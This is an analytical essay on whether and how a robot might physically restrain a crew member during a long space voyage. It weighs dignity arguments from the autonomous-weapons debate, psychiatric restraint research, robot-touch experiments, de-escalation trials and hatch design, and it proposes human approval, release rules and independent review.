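Most of the debate about machines and dignity concerns weapons that select and attack people without further human intervention. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether such weapons can choose targets as well as soldiers do, and whether they should have the power of life and death even if they can. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thought they should not, for four main reasons:

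- Somebody should consider each case before using deadly force. A programmer decides in advance about hypothetical people, much as a legislature does when it makes the death penalty mandatory.
- The weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, who cannot appeal to the attacker's humanity or even hope for mercy.
- People sometimes hold back when the law would let them kill. In 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged Allied bomber to safety when he could have shot it down.
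- The people on whose behalf the weapon kills lose the chance to make a moral choice and take responsibility for it.

Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, similarly argues for a duty never to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged it legitimate in that particular case. Heyns proposes "meaningful human control", which could include a power to override the machine, as long as people have time to use it.

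In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) reviews replies to the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties dignity to a minimum set of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate some of these rights by terrorising civilians, but argues that missiles controlled by a person could too. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity but are not unique in this. She thinks campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, because people disagree about what it means, and she is more convinced by the objection that machines don't understand the situations they are in. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow also finds the theoretical case against these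 weapons weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to justify a ban.

### What changes when the person survives

A restrained person, unlike a dead one, can be given an explanation, an apology or compensation. Heyns's arguments from the right to life therefore apply to restraint only because restraint occasionally kills, but his other arguments don't depend on the person dying.

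The objection to deciding in advance applies almost unchanged here. Whoever gives a robot a standing order to seize anyone who touches the hatch makes that decision before knowing who will touch it or why. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a legal study of automated guard systems, concludes that the duty to protect life requires people to be actively engaged in every use of force in law enforcement. It adds that even a very short detention can legally count as a deprivation of liberty, which gives the state greater responsibilities towards the person. The study also mentions a magazine's claim in 2009 that the Guardium, an unmanned patrol vehicle, had already "detained one fence-crosser". It treats this as an allegation and doesn't suggest that the vehicle gripped anyone.

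Losing the chance to appeal for mercy may matter more in restraint than in war. Heyns admits that a soldier under attack often has no real chance to plead, whereas someone held by a robot can plead the whole time. Software can recognise the words "please let go" but cannot be moved by them. If a crewmate is listening and can open the gripper, the plea still reaches someone who might feel compassion.

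Heyns took more than one position on machines using force outside war. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the Red Cross committee's law blog, quotes his view that using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement is an "affront to human dignity". Taken literally, that would rule out even a robot arm that a crewmate operates remotely. But in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016), Heyns rejects only fully autonomous weapons for police work. He accepts that machines under meaningful human control can extend people's abilities, and wants higher standards of responsibility in return. This narrower objection could allow a robot that grips only when a crewmate approves.

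### What restrained patients remember

No robot is known to have held a struggling person, so nobody can say from experience whether being held by one is more humiliating than being held by people. The closest evidence comes from hospital patients.

Lanthén, Rask and Sunnqvist (2015), in *Psychiatric Patients Experiences with Mechanical Restraints*, interviewed five men and five women in Sweden whom staff had strapped down. Several described intense fear, often because they didn't know what would happen next or how long the straps would stay on. One remembered the staff working in near silence and talking to each other over the patient's head about the buckles. Another remembered a nurse who touched the patient's arm and asked if he could do anything. The patient asked him to keep his hand there, "because it felt so safe". Some said the straps themselves had made them feel safe by preventing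 them from hurting themselves. Almost all of them thought calm, professional staff could have prevented the worst of the experience.

Butterworth, Wood and Rowe (2022), in *Patients' and staff members' experiences of restrictive practices*, also found mixed experiences in 12 studies of psychiatric patients. Some patients in five studies had feared for their lives, while some in seven had felt comforted and safe. Patients in eight studies complained that staff had not communicated with them during or after the restraint, and only one study described staff explaining it well. Eladi, Sanga and Ambikile (2026), in *Patients' experiences and perceptions of physical restraint in psychiatric care*, also heard about benefits and serious harms from 14 patients in Tanzania.

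Some of the worst humiliations patients describe did nothing to make the restraint more effective. In *Experiences of Individuals Who Were Physically Restrained in the Emergency Department*, one patient recalls lying strapped to a bed with no clothes or cover while people walked past the open curtain. Another says a nurse pushed her face, ignored her when she said she couldn't breathe, and gave her the finger once she was tied up. In Butterworth and colleagues' review, a patient who had suffered abuse was reminded of it when staff pulled down her clothes to give an injection.

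These interviews show what can matter to a restrained person, but not how common those concerns are. The Swedish patients were volunteers, some recruited through patient organisations, and they may have had unusually strong memories. The interviewer had led restraint teams, which may have affected what people told him and what he noticed.

A robot would not laugh at the person or make an obscene gesture. It could tell her exactly how long the current hold would last, which would address one of the patients' main fears. But the Swedish patients wanted information from one person who was paying attention to them, and a recorded announcement would supply only the information. Unless a crewmate stayed with her, there would also be nobody to put a hand on her arm.

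People differ in whether they want company while restrained. *Stuck between a rock and an unnecessarily hard place* reports interviews with people who have severe dissociative states, in which they feel cut off from themselves or their surroundings. One was hurt that staff scrolled on their phones while she lay in restraint belts. Another needed as little interaction as possible, and might have preferred a silent machine. A crew could ask each member before the voyage what they would want, but someone would still have to watch the breathing of anyone restrained.

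### Being treated as an object

*A New Perspective on Human Rights in the Use of Physical Restraint* describes a patient who sang and screamed to stay awake after staff gave tranquillisers. The staff took this for aggression, gave more medication and prolonged the restraint. They treated the patient as an object by managing the patient's body without finding out the patient's reasons, so being restrained by a person does not rule out such treatment. But a member of staff could have stopped and asked why the patient was singing. A robot would ask only if its designers had foreseen the need, and otherwise it would probably make the same mistake every time.

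Hardly anyone feels insulted by a locked door, even though it too can't respond to people's reasons. One explanation is that a door blocks everyone alike, whereas a robot that follows one woman down a corridor is acting on a judgement about her in particular. If nobody has checked that judgement or will listen to her reply, she has good reason to say that the crew is treating her as a thing to be managed.

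Another argument that restraint by a machine is degrading in itself draws on an account of dignity that Sharkey discusses, in which everyone now shares a high rank and force from a lesser being would be degrading. But a strap has no higher rank than a robot, and people who object to straps rarely do so for that reason. Nothing in Birnbacher's list of rights is specific to machines either. A ten-second hold that keeps the psychotic woman from the hatch is partly for her own sake and leaves her most of her freedom, but an all-day hold could breach the minimum of freedom on his list, whether a robot, a nurse or a belt held her.

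### Force that nobody answers for

Heyns points out that it would be futile to jail or fine a robot. It would be just as futile to punish a restraint belt, but a patient can ask the nurse who fastened it to explain why. If a crewmate approved the robot's grip, the restrained woman can ask him what he saw, why he thought talking wouldn't work, and whether he would do it again. He may be ashamed of his answer, and she can decide whether to forgive him.

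If a robot acts alone to restrain someone, nobody has decided to seize that person in particular. The people who chose the robot's rules can compensate her, but they cannot give her anyone's reasons for deciding to seize her. This is the strongest of the three claims against a robot that acts without approval. It weakens once a crewmate confirms an emergency hold, because that crewmate has then taken responsibility for continuing it.

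So being held by a machine is worse than being held by a person when nobody has considered the restrained person's case and nobody is listening to them. If a crewmate has decided on the hold and stays beside the person, neither the claim about objects nor the claim about answers shows that using a robot makes the restraint worse. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it feels worse.

### Experiments on touch and orders

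In *Touched by a Robot?* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2011), a robotic nurse wiped the forearms of 56 people. It told some that it was cleaning their skin and others that it was comforting them, and it warned only half of the participants before touching them. The movement was always the same, but people responded more favourably when they thought the robot was cleaning. They also tended to prefer having no warning, but that result was inconclusive. Both findings are a problem for a restraint robot, because people judge a robot's touch partly by what they think it is for, and a nurse's soothing words may not have the same effect when a robot says them.

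*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) looked at gentler contact. Participants inflated a balloon on a screen, and each pump made it more likely to burst. In one condition, when they wanted to stop before 50 pumps, a robot encouraged them to continue and invited them to shake hands, give a high-five or touch its head. The researchers compared this with more intense touch, with a robot that only talked and gestured, and with no robot. In a second study, participants touched a box instead. As the title states, touching the robot influenced people's attitudes and behaviour. But participants were free to refuse the robot's invitation, so the results are little guide to how people would respond to a robot restraining them.

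People seem to obey robots to some extent, but less than they obey other people. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked 27 people to rename computer files, a deliberately tedious task. When participants tried to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to go on. Eighty-six per cent of those with the human continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent of those with the robot. The groups were small, and nobody was frightened or delirious, as a person facing restraint might be. Still, if people defy robots more readily, sending a robot instead of a crewmate to give an order might lead to more restraints.

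### Is a calm machine experienced as calm?

The best argument for the robot starts from Heyns's concession that machines may avoid mistakes, and even atrocities, that people commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge. Suppose a crew member has just broken a colleague's nose. The people trying to hold him are frightened and angry, and one of them is bleeding, whereas a robot would have no desire for revenge.

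The commander who directs the robot may be biased, so the robot's impartiality protects the restrained person only if the people who approve and watch the hold are reasonably impartial too.

A robot also doesn't panic, but it may not seem calm. The Swedish patients valued composure in staff but complained of staff who were cold, clinical and silent. Composure probably reassures people because it comes from someone who could have lost their temper and chose to be kind. A robot that moves at a steady speed and speaks in an even voice might seem more like the silent staff than like a kind person. If it tightened its grip when someone struggled, they might well experience that as anger. No experiment described here tests this. Researchers could begin by holding healthy volunteers lightly, letting them end the hold at any time, and comparing a robot alone with the same robot accompanied by a person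 who talks to them.

A robot's ability to record is a clearer advantage. The emergency patient said that a policeman saw the nurse's gesture and did nothing, and a camera would have preserved evidence of it. But a camera would also have filmed the other patient lying naked, and on a small vessel the restrained person eats with everyone who might see such a recording. She should be able to see the record, and only investigators should see the video without her consent. A force log can show that the grip stayed below 160 N, but it would not record the crew laughing.

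A robot could also spare crewmates from hurting someone they must go on living with. Butterworth and colleagues cite research in which hospital staff who had restrained patients reported guilt, self-doubt and a sense of failure at their job. But restraining someone by hand is unpleasant, which also gives people a reason to avoid it, and patients in the review already felt that staff used restraint too readily.

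### Living together afterwards

After being restrained in a hospital, a patient eventually goes home, and the nurses leave every evening. On a voyage to Mars the crew can't leave, so the woman from the hatch might have breakfast the next day with the commander who ordered the hold, while the robot that held her unloads supplies behind them.

The nearest comparison is restraint in psychiatric wards. Some Swedish patients slept badly after being restrained or thought about it every day, and a 2019 review cited by Butterworth and colleagues put the rate of post-traumatic stress disorder after restraint at 25 to 47 per cent. One Swedish patient became careful about what to tell doctors, which would be more dangerous aboard a vessel with only one doctor.

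A restrained crew member might direct some of her anger at the robot rather than at her crewmates, which would make it easier to live with them, and swearing at a robot hurts nobody's feelings. But this would work only while she held the robot responsible, and in a well-run system she would know that a crewmate had approved the hold. Telling her that "the robot did it" would protect the commander but deny her the explanation she was owed.

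The Swedish interviewees wanted to talk through the restraint with staff afterwards, hear the staff's version and give their own in writing. A patient in Butterworth and colleagues' review felt better after nurses went through her records with her. On a vessel, the person who approved the hold should take part in this conversation, but someone else should lead it. If the hold was a mistake, the person who approved it should apologise. An apology generated by the robot would not be enough, because the robot would lose nothing by making it and it would not commit anyone to acting differently.

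The crew must also decide what to do with the robot. If they can do without it, they could switch it off or keep it out of her sleeping area until she agrees to its return. If they need it for repairs, they could remove the gripper that held her and have the robot announce itself before entering a room. How it responds to touch also matters. In *Hey, robot! An investigation of getting robot's attention through touch* (2022), 26 people touched the hand of a small humanoid robot called Nao and 28 touched that of a larger one called Pepper. With both robots, people found it most appropriate for the hand to move back. They had no reason to fear the robots, but someone who does may have even more need to see the robot move back when touched.

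## What could a vessel use in place of a robot's grip?

Holding someone who resists can obstruct their breathing, injure their joints and leave lasting resentment. A vessel can often avoid these risks by restricting access to hatches, corridors or tools instead of holding the person. For example, NASA fitted locks to space shuttle hatches after a crew feared that a despondent payload specialist might open one.

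### The alternatives compared

No known trial has compared the alternatives aboard a vessel, so the times in the table are estimates.

| Alternative | How fast it works | What it requires | How it fails | Liberty it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and calming | Seconds to minutes | A trusted crewmate who is awake and nearby | The person cannot follow, or keeps going | None |
| Removing tools | Minutes to hours | Knowing where every tool is | The crew lack a tool they need, or the person finds another | Little |
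| A hatch that needs two people | Already in place | Two controls that one person cannot reach together | A lone survivor cannot get out, or an accomplice helps | Little, and the same for everyone |
| Locking someone out of a critical area | Seconds | A strong door between the person and the area | The person is already inside, or the crew need them there | Access to part of the vessel |
| Confinement to a cabin | Minutes | A way to get the person inside, and someone to watch | Fire, flooding or self-injury | Almost all freedom of movement |
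| A robot that blocks the way | 5–10 seconds | A narrow passage and a robot nearby | The person gets past, or the robot obstructs rescuers | One route, for a short time |
| Crew hold the person while a robot monitors | As long as the crew take to arrive | Several people and a clear view of the chest | The crew miss or ignore the alarm | All movement, for a short time |

A hatch that opens only when two people press buttons 3 metres apart at the same time would stop anyone acting alone, whether psychotic, suicidal or murderous. But it could also trap the first person to reach a hatch on an escape route, who may be alone. NASA's current standard for crewed spacecraft requires every hatch and door to be operable by one person, from either side and without tools, in no more than 60 seconds in normal use, so a two-person interlock would need an exception. The standard also requires two separate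 steps to unlatch a hatch, but these are meant to prevent accidents, and one person can perform both.

Spacecraft hatches have endangered crews both by opening too easily and by staying shut. NASA's *Vehicle Hatches* (2023) recounts how an explosive hatch, designed for quick escape, blew too early after Gus Grissom's Mercury capsule splashed down in 1961. He got out, but the capsule took on water and sank. In 1967 Grissom and two crewmates died in the Apollo 1 fire, when rising pressure sealed their hatch too tightly for them to open.

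A delay may be a better compromise than requiring a second person. When someone pulled the handle, an alarm would sound and the latch would stay locked for 40 seconds. If unlatching then took 10 seconds, one person could still open the hatch within NASA's limit for normal use, and the crew would have 40 more seconds to reach it. Escaping a fire may require a faster exit, so the hatch would also need an emergency release, which a person determined to open it could also use.

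If people have to hold someone themselves, a robot could track the time and the person's breathing, which are easy to overlook in a struggle. *What Might a Good Compassionate Force Protocol Look Like?* (George, 2021) describes a hospital protocol in which staff never leave a restrained patient unattended, and calmly and evenly tell the patient what is happening. A robot could call out the elapsed time and sound an alarm if the person's chest stopped moving. But the people holding the person may block its view, so the crew should not take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the person is breathing well.

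### What has reduced restraint in hospitals

Conversation and calming have the most evidence behind them. Celofiga, Kores Plesnicar and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of De-Escalation in Reducing Aggression and Coercion in Acute Psychiatric Units*, randomly divided Slovenia's six psychiatric hospitals into two groups. Staff in one group had 16 hours of training in de-escalation, which means calming people through words, tone, posture and distance. Over five months, the hospitals with trained staff had 73 per cent fewer aggressive incidents per day of treatment than the others, and 70 per cent fewer restraints for aggression, though the restraints that still took place were no shorter.

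The true effect may be smaller. The groups had similar rates of aggression beforehand, but six hospitals are too few for random allocation to even out other differences. Involuntary patients made up 22 per cent of the untrained group and 9 per cent of the trained one. The staff who recorded incidents also knew whether they had received the training.

A larger English trial found a smaller benefit. Bowers, James and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, studied 31 wards at 15 hospitals. Sixteen wards adopted ten simple measures known as Safewards. For example, nurses said something good about each patient at every handover, looked out for bad news patients might receive, and kept a box of calming objects such as music players and textured blankets. The other wards had a programme to improve the staff's own health, and the researchers told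 both groups to expect fewer incidents.

On shifts when incidents occurred, the Safewards wards had 15 per cent fewer conflicts (95 per cent interval 6 to 24) and 26 per cent fewer uses of restraint, seclusion, forced medication and similar measures (10 to 34). The proportion of shifts without any incident did not change significantly, which makes the result less useful for a crew, who need to prevent even one incident. Nurses returned fewer than half of the forms in the final phase, although the benefit persisted under most of the assumptions the researchers tried about the missing forms.

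Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues (2025), in *Maximising relational capabilities and minimising restrictive practices in acute mental health units*, compared three Australian units that adopted a four-step method of calming patients with three that did not. Over a year, the combined rate of seclusion, physical restraint and sedative or antipsychotic injections was 35 per cent lower in the units using the method. The researchers did not assign the units at random, and rates within the units rose and fell during the year.

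A robot that scored a crewmate's agitation would probably help little unless someone aboard knew how to respond. The *Scoping review of interventions that reduce mechanical restraint in the emergency department* found that training and crisis teams reduced restraint, but two studies in which staff received only a scale for scoring agitation found no significant reduction. Only one of the review's 13 studies had a low risk of bias.

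A six-person crew could not copy everything that works on a ward, where a hospital can bring in fresh staff and replace a nurse whom the patient fears. *Mechanical restraint in inpatient psychiatric settings* (Whiting, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of 2,927 restraints in Denmark and Norway. Mandatory reviews, patient involvement and a lack of overcrowding were associated with fewer restraints, and substitute staff and separate space for disturbed patients helped explain the difference between the countries. A crew could review incidents and involve the patient, but it has no substitute staff and little space.

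There is also a gap in the evidence on de-escalation for people like the woman at the hatch. Celofiga and colleagues cite a review of 345 studies that found no randomised trial of de-escalation for aggression caused by psychosis. Talking may not stop someone who believes the air outside is safe, even if they listen politely.

The effects of training could also wear off on a long voyage, so a crew would need to keep practising. *Number of Seclusions in the Netherlands Higher* reports that seclusions rose after a national programme to reduce them ended, even after correction for a growing number of involuntary admissions. Even so, training six people for 16 hours each is cheap compared with a robot, and it would help in the many quarrels that never come close to violence.

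### Why a locked cabin is not harmless

Patients may look back on seclusion less negatively than on being strapped down. Whiting and colleagues describe a randomised comparison of the two, in which both groups reported similar levels of coercion after four weeks. About 18 months later, the patients who had been strapped down gave significantly worse ratings on six of nine questions. But *Factors associated with seclusion and restraint on admission to forensic psychiatric hospitals* cites research in which patients found seclusion punitive and emotionally harmful, and some were physically injured or died. George reports that some patients felt abandoned, while others felt protected and welcomed the chance to collect themselves.

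A person alone in a cabin can still use a cable, a sheet or a broken screen to injure themselves. A camera would show this only if someone were watching, and that person would then have to reach the cabin and open it. On a six-person vessel, watching one crewmate round the clock takes each of the other five nearly five hours a day.

The vessel adds dangers that hospitals rarely face:

- **Fire.** Smoke may reach the cabin before anyone can unlock it, and the person inside cannot fetch a mask or find another way out.
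- **Flooding.** If a door 0.8 metres wide opens towards water 1 metre deep, the water presses on it with about 3,900 N, roughly the weight of 400 kg. Nobody could then push it open.
- **Loss of pressure.** In 1997 a cargo craft struck the Mir space station, and the crew struggled to close a hatch against the leak. NASA's standard mentions both the rushing air and objects in the hatchway. A crew fighting such a leak may have no time to free someone from a cabin.
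- **Stale air.** A resting person breathes out about 15 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. In a sealed cabin of 2 cubic metres with no ventilation, the level would reach 3 per cent, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, in about four hours. An agitated person would get there sooner.

A lock that works only from outside would also conflict with NASA's requirement that one person can operate any door from either side. Even an unlocked door may jam. On a 1996 shuttle mission, a loose screw in the mechanism stopped astronauts from opening the outer airlock hatch, and NASA had to cancel two spacewalks.

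If every lock were connected to one system, a single fault or stolen password could confine the whole crew at once, whereas a robot with two arms can hold only one or two people. Cabins should therefore have ordinary handles inside, and any lock used to confine someone should be separate from the ship's computers. A crewmate could fit the lock by hand after the decision to confine that person, and stay close enough to remove it.

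### Twenty metres from the hatch

A hypothetical ship rotates to create artificial gravity, so its six crew members can walk. Radio signals take 10 minutes to reach Earth. A woman in acute psychosis leaves her cabin and walks at 1 metre per second towards a hatch 20 metres away. The hatch opens outwards onto vacuum, so cabin pressure does not hold it shut, and unlatching it takes 10 seconds. Unless something stops her, the hatch will open 30 seconds after she leaves her cabin.

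A corridor sensor sounds an alarm after 2 seconds. After 5 seconds, the engineer and the doctor start running at 2 metres per second, the engineer from 10 metres behind her starting point and the doctor from 40 metres behind it. The commander is watching a camera in the control room, and the other two crew members are asleep. All these figures are assumptions, and the alarm and the crew's movements are the same in each design.

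| Time | Gripping robot beside the hatch | Interlocked hatch and blocking robot | Crew with no robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–17 s | The commander approves or refuses a hold | The robot is across the corridor by 8 s. She reaches it at 12 s and the engineer reaches her at 16 s | The engineer runs after her and calls her name |
| 18–20 s | She comes within reach and the gripper closes on her forearm. The engineer arrives | The engineer talks to her as she tries to get past the robot | She reaches the latch just as the engineer arrives |
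| 20–30 s | She pulls against the grip while the engineer talks to her | She squeezes past at 22 s and reaches the hatch at 30 s | The engineer has 10 seconds to get her away from the latch |
| 35 s | The doctor arrives and checks her breathing | The doctor arrives. The latch has not moved | The doctor finds a struggle, or an open hatch |
| 60 s | The engineer has pinned the latch, and the doctor opens the gripper | The engineer and doctor are still talking to her | Two people are holding her, and others are on their way |
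| 20 min 5 s | Earliest reply from Earth | Earliest reply from Earth | Earliest reply from Earth |

The gripping robot has to find the woman's forearm in a narrow space just as the engineer runs in, and it could seize the wrong person. The commander must decide within 15 seconds whether the woman means to open the hatch or only to look through its window. The robot could wait until she had completed the first of the two unlatching steps, at 25 seconds, which would be much better evidence of her intent. But if the gripper then took 2 seconds to close, only 3 seconds would remain. Once held, she might pull harder than the force limit allows, or fall with her arm still in the gripper.

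If the engineer can secure the latch with the pin at 60 seconds, the crew could have done so before the incident, and then nobody would have needed to hold her.

The interlock only has to detect whether two people are pressing two buttons. The blocking robot has a harder task, because it must slow her down without crushing her against the wall and then let the engineer through. If the robot fails, the latch still holds. She might also attack the engineer, and the crew would then have to hold her by hand. The main risk is that a lone surviving crew member may someday need to leave through that hatch and be unable to open it alone.

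An interlock on the latch alone would still let someone release air through the hatch's valve. NASA's standard requires a manual valve on each side of every hatch, which one person can use to equalise the pressure. The volume of air that escapes into vacuum each second is roughly the area of the opening multiplied by 200 metres per second. Through a 5-square-centimetre opening, a 400-cubic-metre cabin would lose about 1.5 per cent of its pressure in the first minute, so the crew would have time to close the valve. A 4-cubic-metre airlock would lose about half its pressure in 30 seconds. The interlock should therefore cover the valve as well, although this would create the same problem for anyone escaping alone.

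Without a robot, stopping her depends on the engineer. If he starts running 10 seconds later, he arrives just as the hatch opens. If he arrives in time, he has to hold her back alone for 15 seconds. By 90 seconds, four frightened people may be pressing her to the floor under artificial gravity, and people can die when restrained this way. They need to know in advance to keep their weight off her trunk and to turn her on her side.

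A hatch that opened inwards would change the outcome more than any of the robots would. Normal cabin pressure would hold a hatch of 1 square metre shut with a force of about 100,000 N, the weight of ten tonnes, and she could not open it until most of the air had gone. A hatch of this kind trapped the crew in the Apollo 1 fire, so designers would have to provide another way out.

The designs also differ when the alarm is false. If she is well and has gone to inspect a seal she can hear hissing, the gripping robot may seize her, while the blocking robot delays her by a few seconds. The engineer can ask her what she is doing, and then help.

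### What a vessel should show before a robot may grip anyone

The conditions below are a proposal, not an existing standard. The incident suggests that the operator should first show, for each hatch, valve and control, why a lock, a delay or an inner door would not be enough. The operators of many vessels could not show this. Choosing a stable crew is not an alternative, because even excellent selection leaves some risk of serious behavioural problems, according to NASA's evidence report *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders*.

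The operator should then test the gripper's release more thoroughly than its grip. Engineers could cut the power while the gripper holds a dummy that twists, falls and goes limp. The gripper would have to open 2,995 times in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails to open in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

A different test is needed for judgement, in which the robot could travel with its gripper disabled and record each time it would have asked to hold someone. If it made no mistaken requests in 500 days, the true rate could still be as high as three per 500-day mission, at the same level of confidence. Lowering that limit to one mistake in ten missions would take 30 such missions without an error. Antarctic stations and ships could supply the data sooner, though their crews behave differently from people in orbit.

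Medical checks would have to start sooner than in hospitals. US hospital rules, which George summarises, require an evaluation within one hour of restraint, but someone who has been struggling violently can die within minutes. A crewmate with no other task should be beside the person within 60 seconds and check their speech, breathing, skin colour and the circulation in the held hand every minute. The doctor should examine them within five minutes and look for physical causes such as low oxygen or low blood sugar.

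In addition to obeying a crewmate's order to let go, the robot should open its gripper when

- the person says that they cannot breathe, or suddenly goes still,
- the hatch is secure or the person is no longer near it,
- a sensor, the computer or the power supply fails,
- nobody is beside the person after 60 seconds, or
- the hold has lasted five minutes in total, by which time people should have taken over.

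The five-minute limit is a judgement, and a crew might reasonably choose a shorter one.

The log should include requests the commander refused as well as the holds that took place, because without the refusals nobody could calculate how often the robot was wrong. It should also record what the crew tried before using force, so that investigators can see whether the robot is replacing conversation.

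A review should follow every hold, even one that everybody thinks was justified. In *Outcomes of Restrictive Practice Review Meetings in an Acute Mental Health Unit*, Daguman, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied review meetings in Australia that focused on what nurses had done well rather than on discipline. They report that seclusion fell significantly after the meetings began, but their before-and-after study of one unit cannot rule out other causes.

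The crew should not be the only judges of their own conduct. Whiting and colleagues cite Danish figures showing that about one in six patients complained after mechanical restraint, and that the authorities found the restraint unlawful or unjustified for about one in 25 of all those restrained. An independent panel on Earth could examine the log and hear from the person the robot held. A ten-minute signal delay rules out help from Earth during the incident but hardly matters for a review. After any injury or mistaken hold, the gripper should stay disabled for use on people until the panel has found the cause. The robot could still block a corridor, carry a mask to someone or time a hold by the crew.
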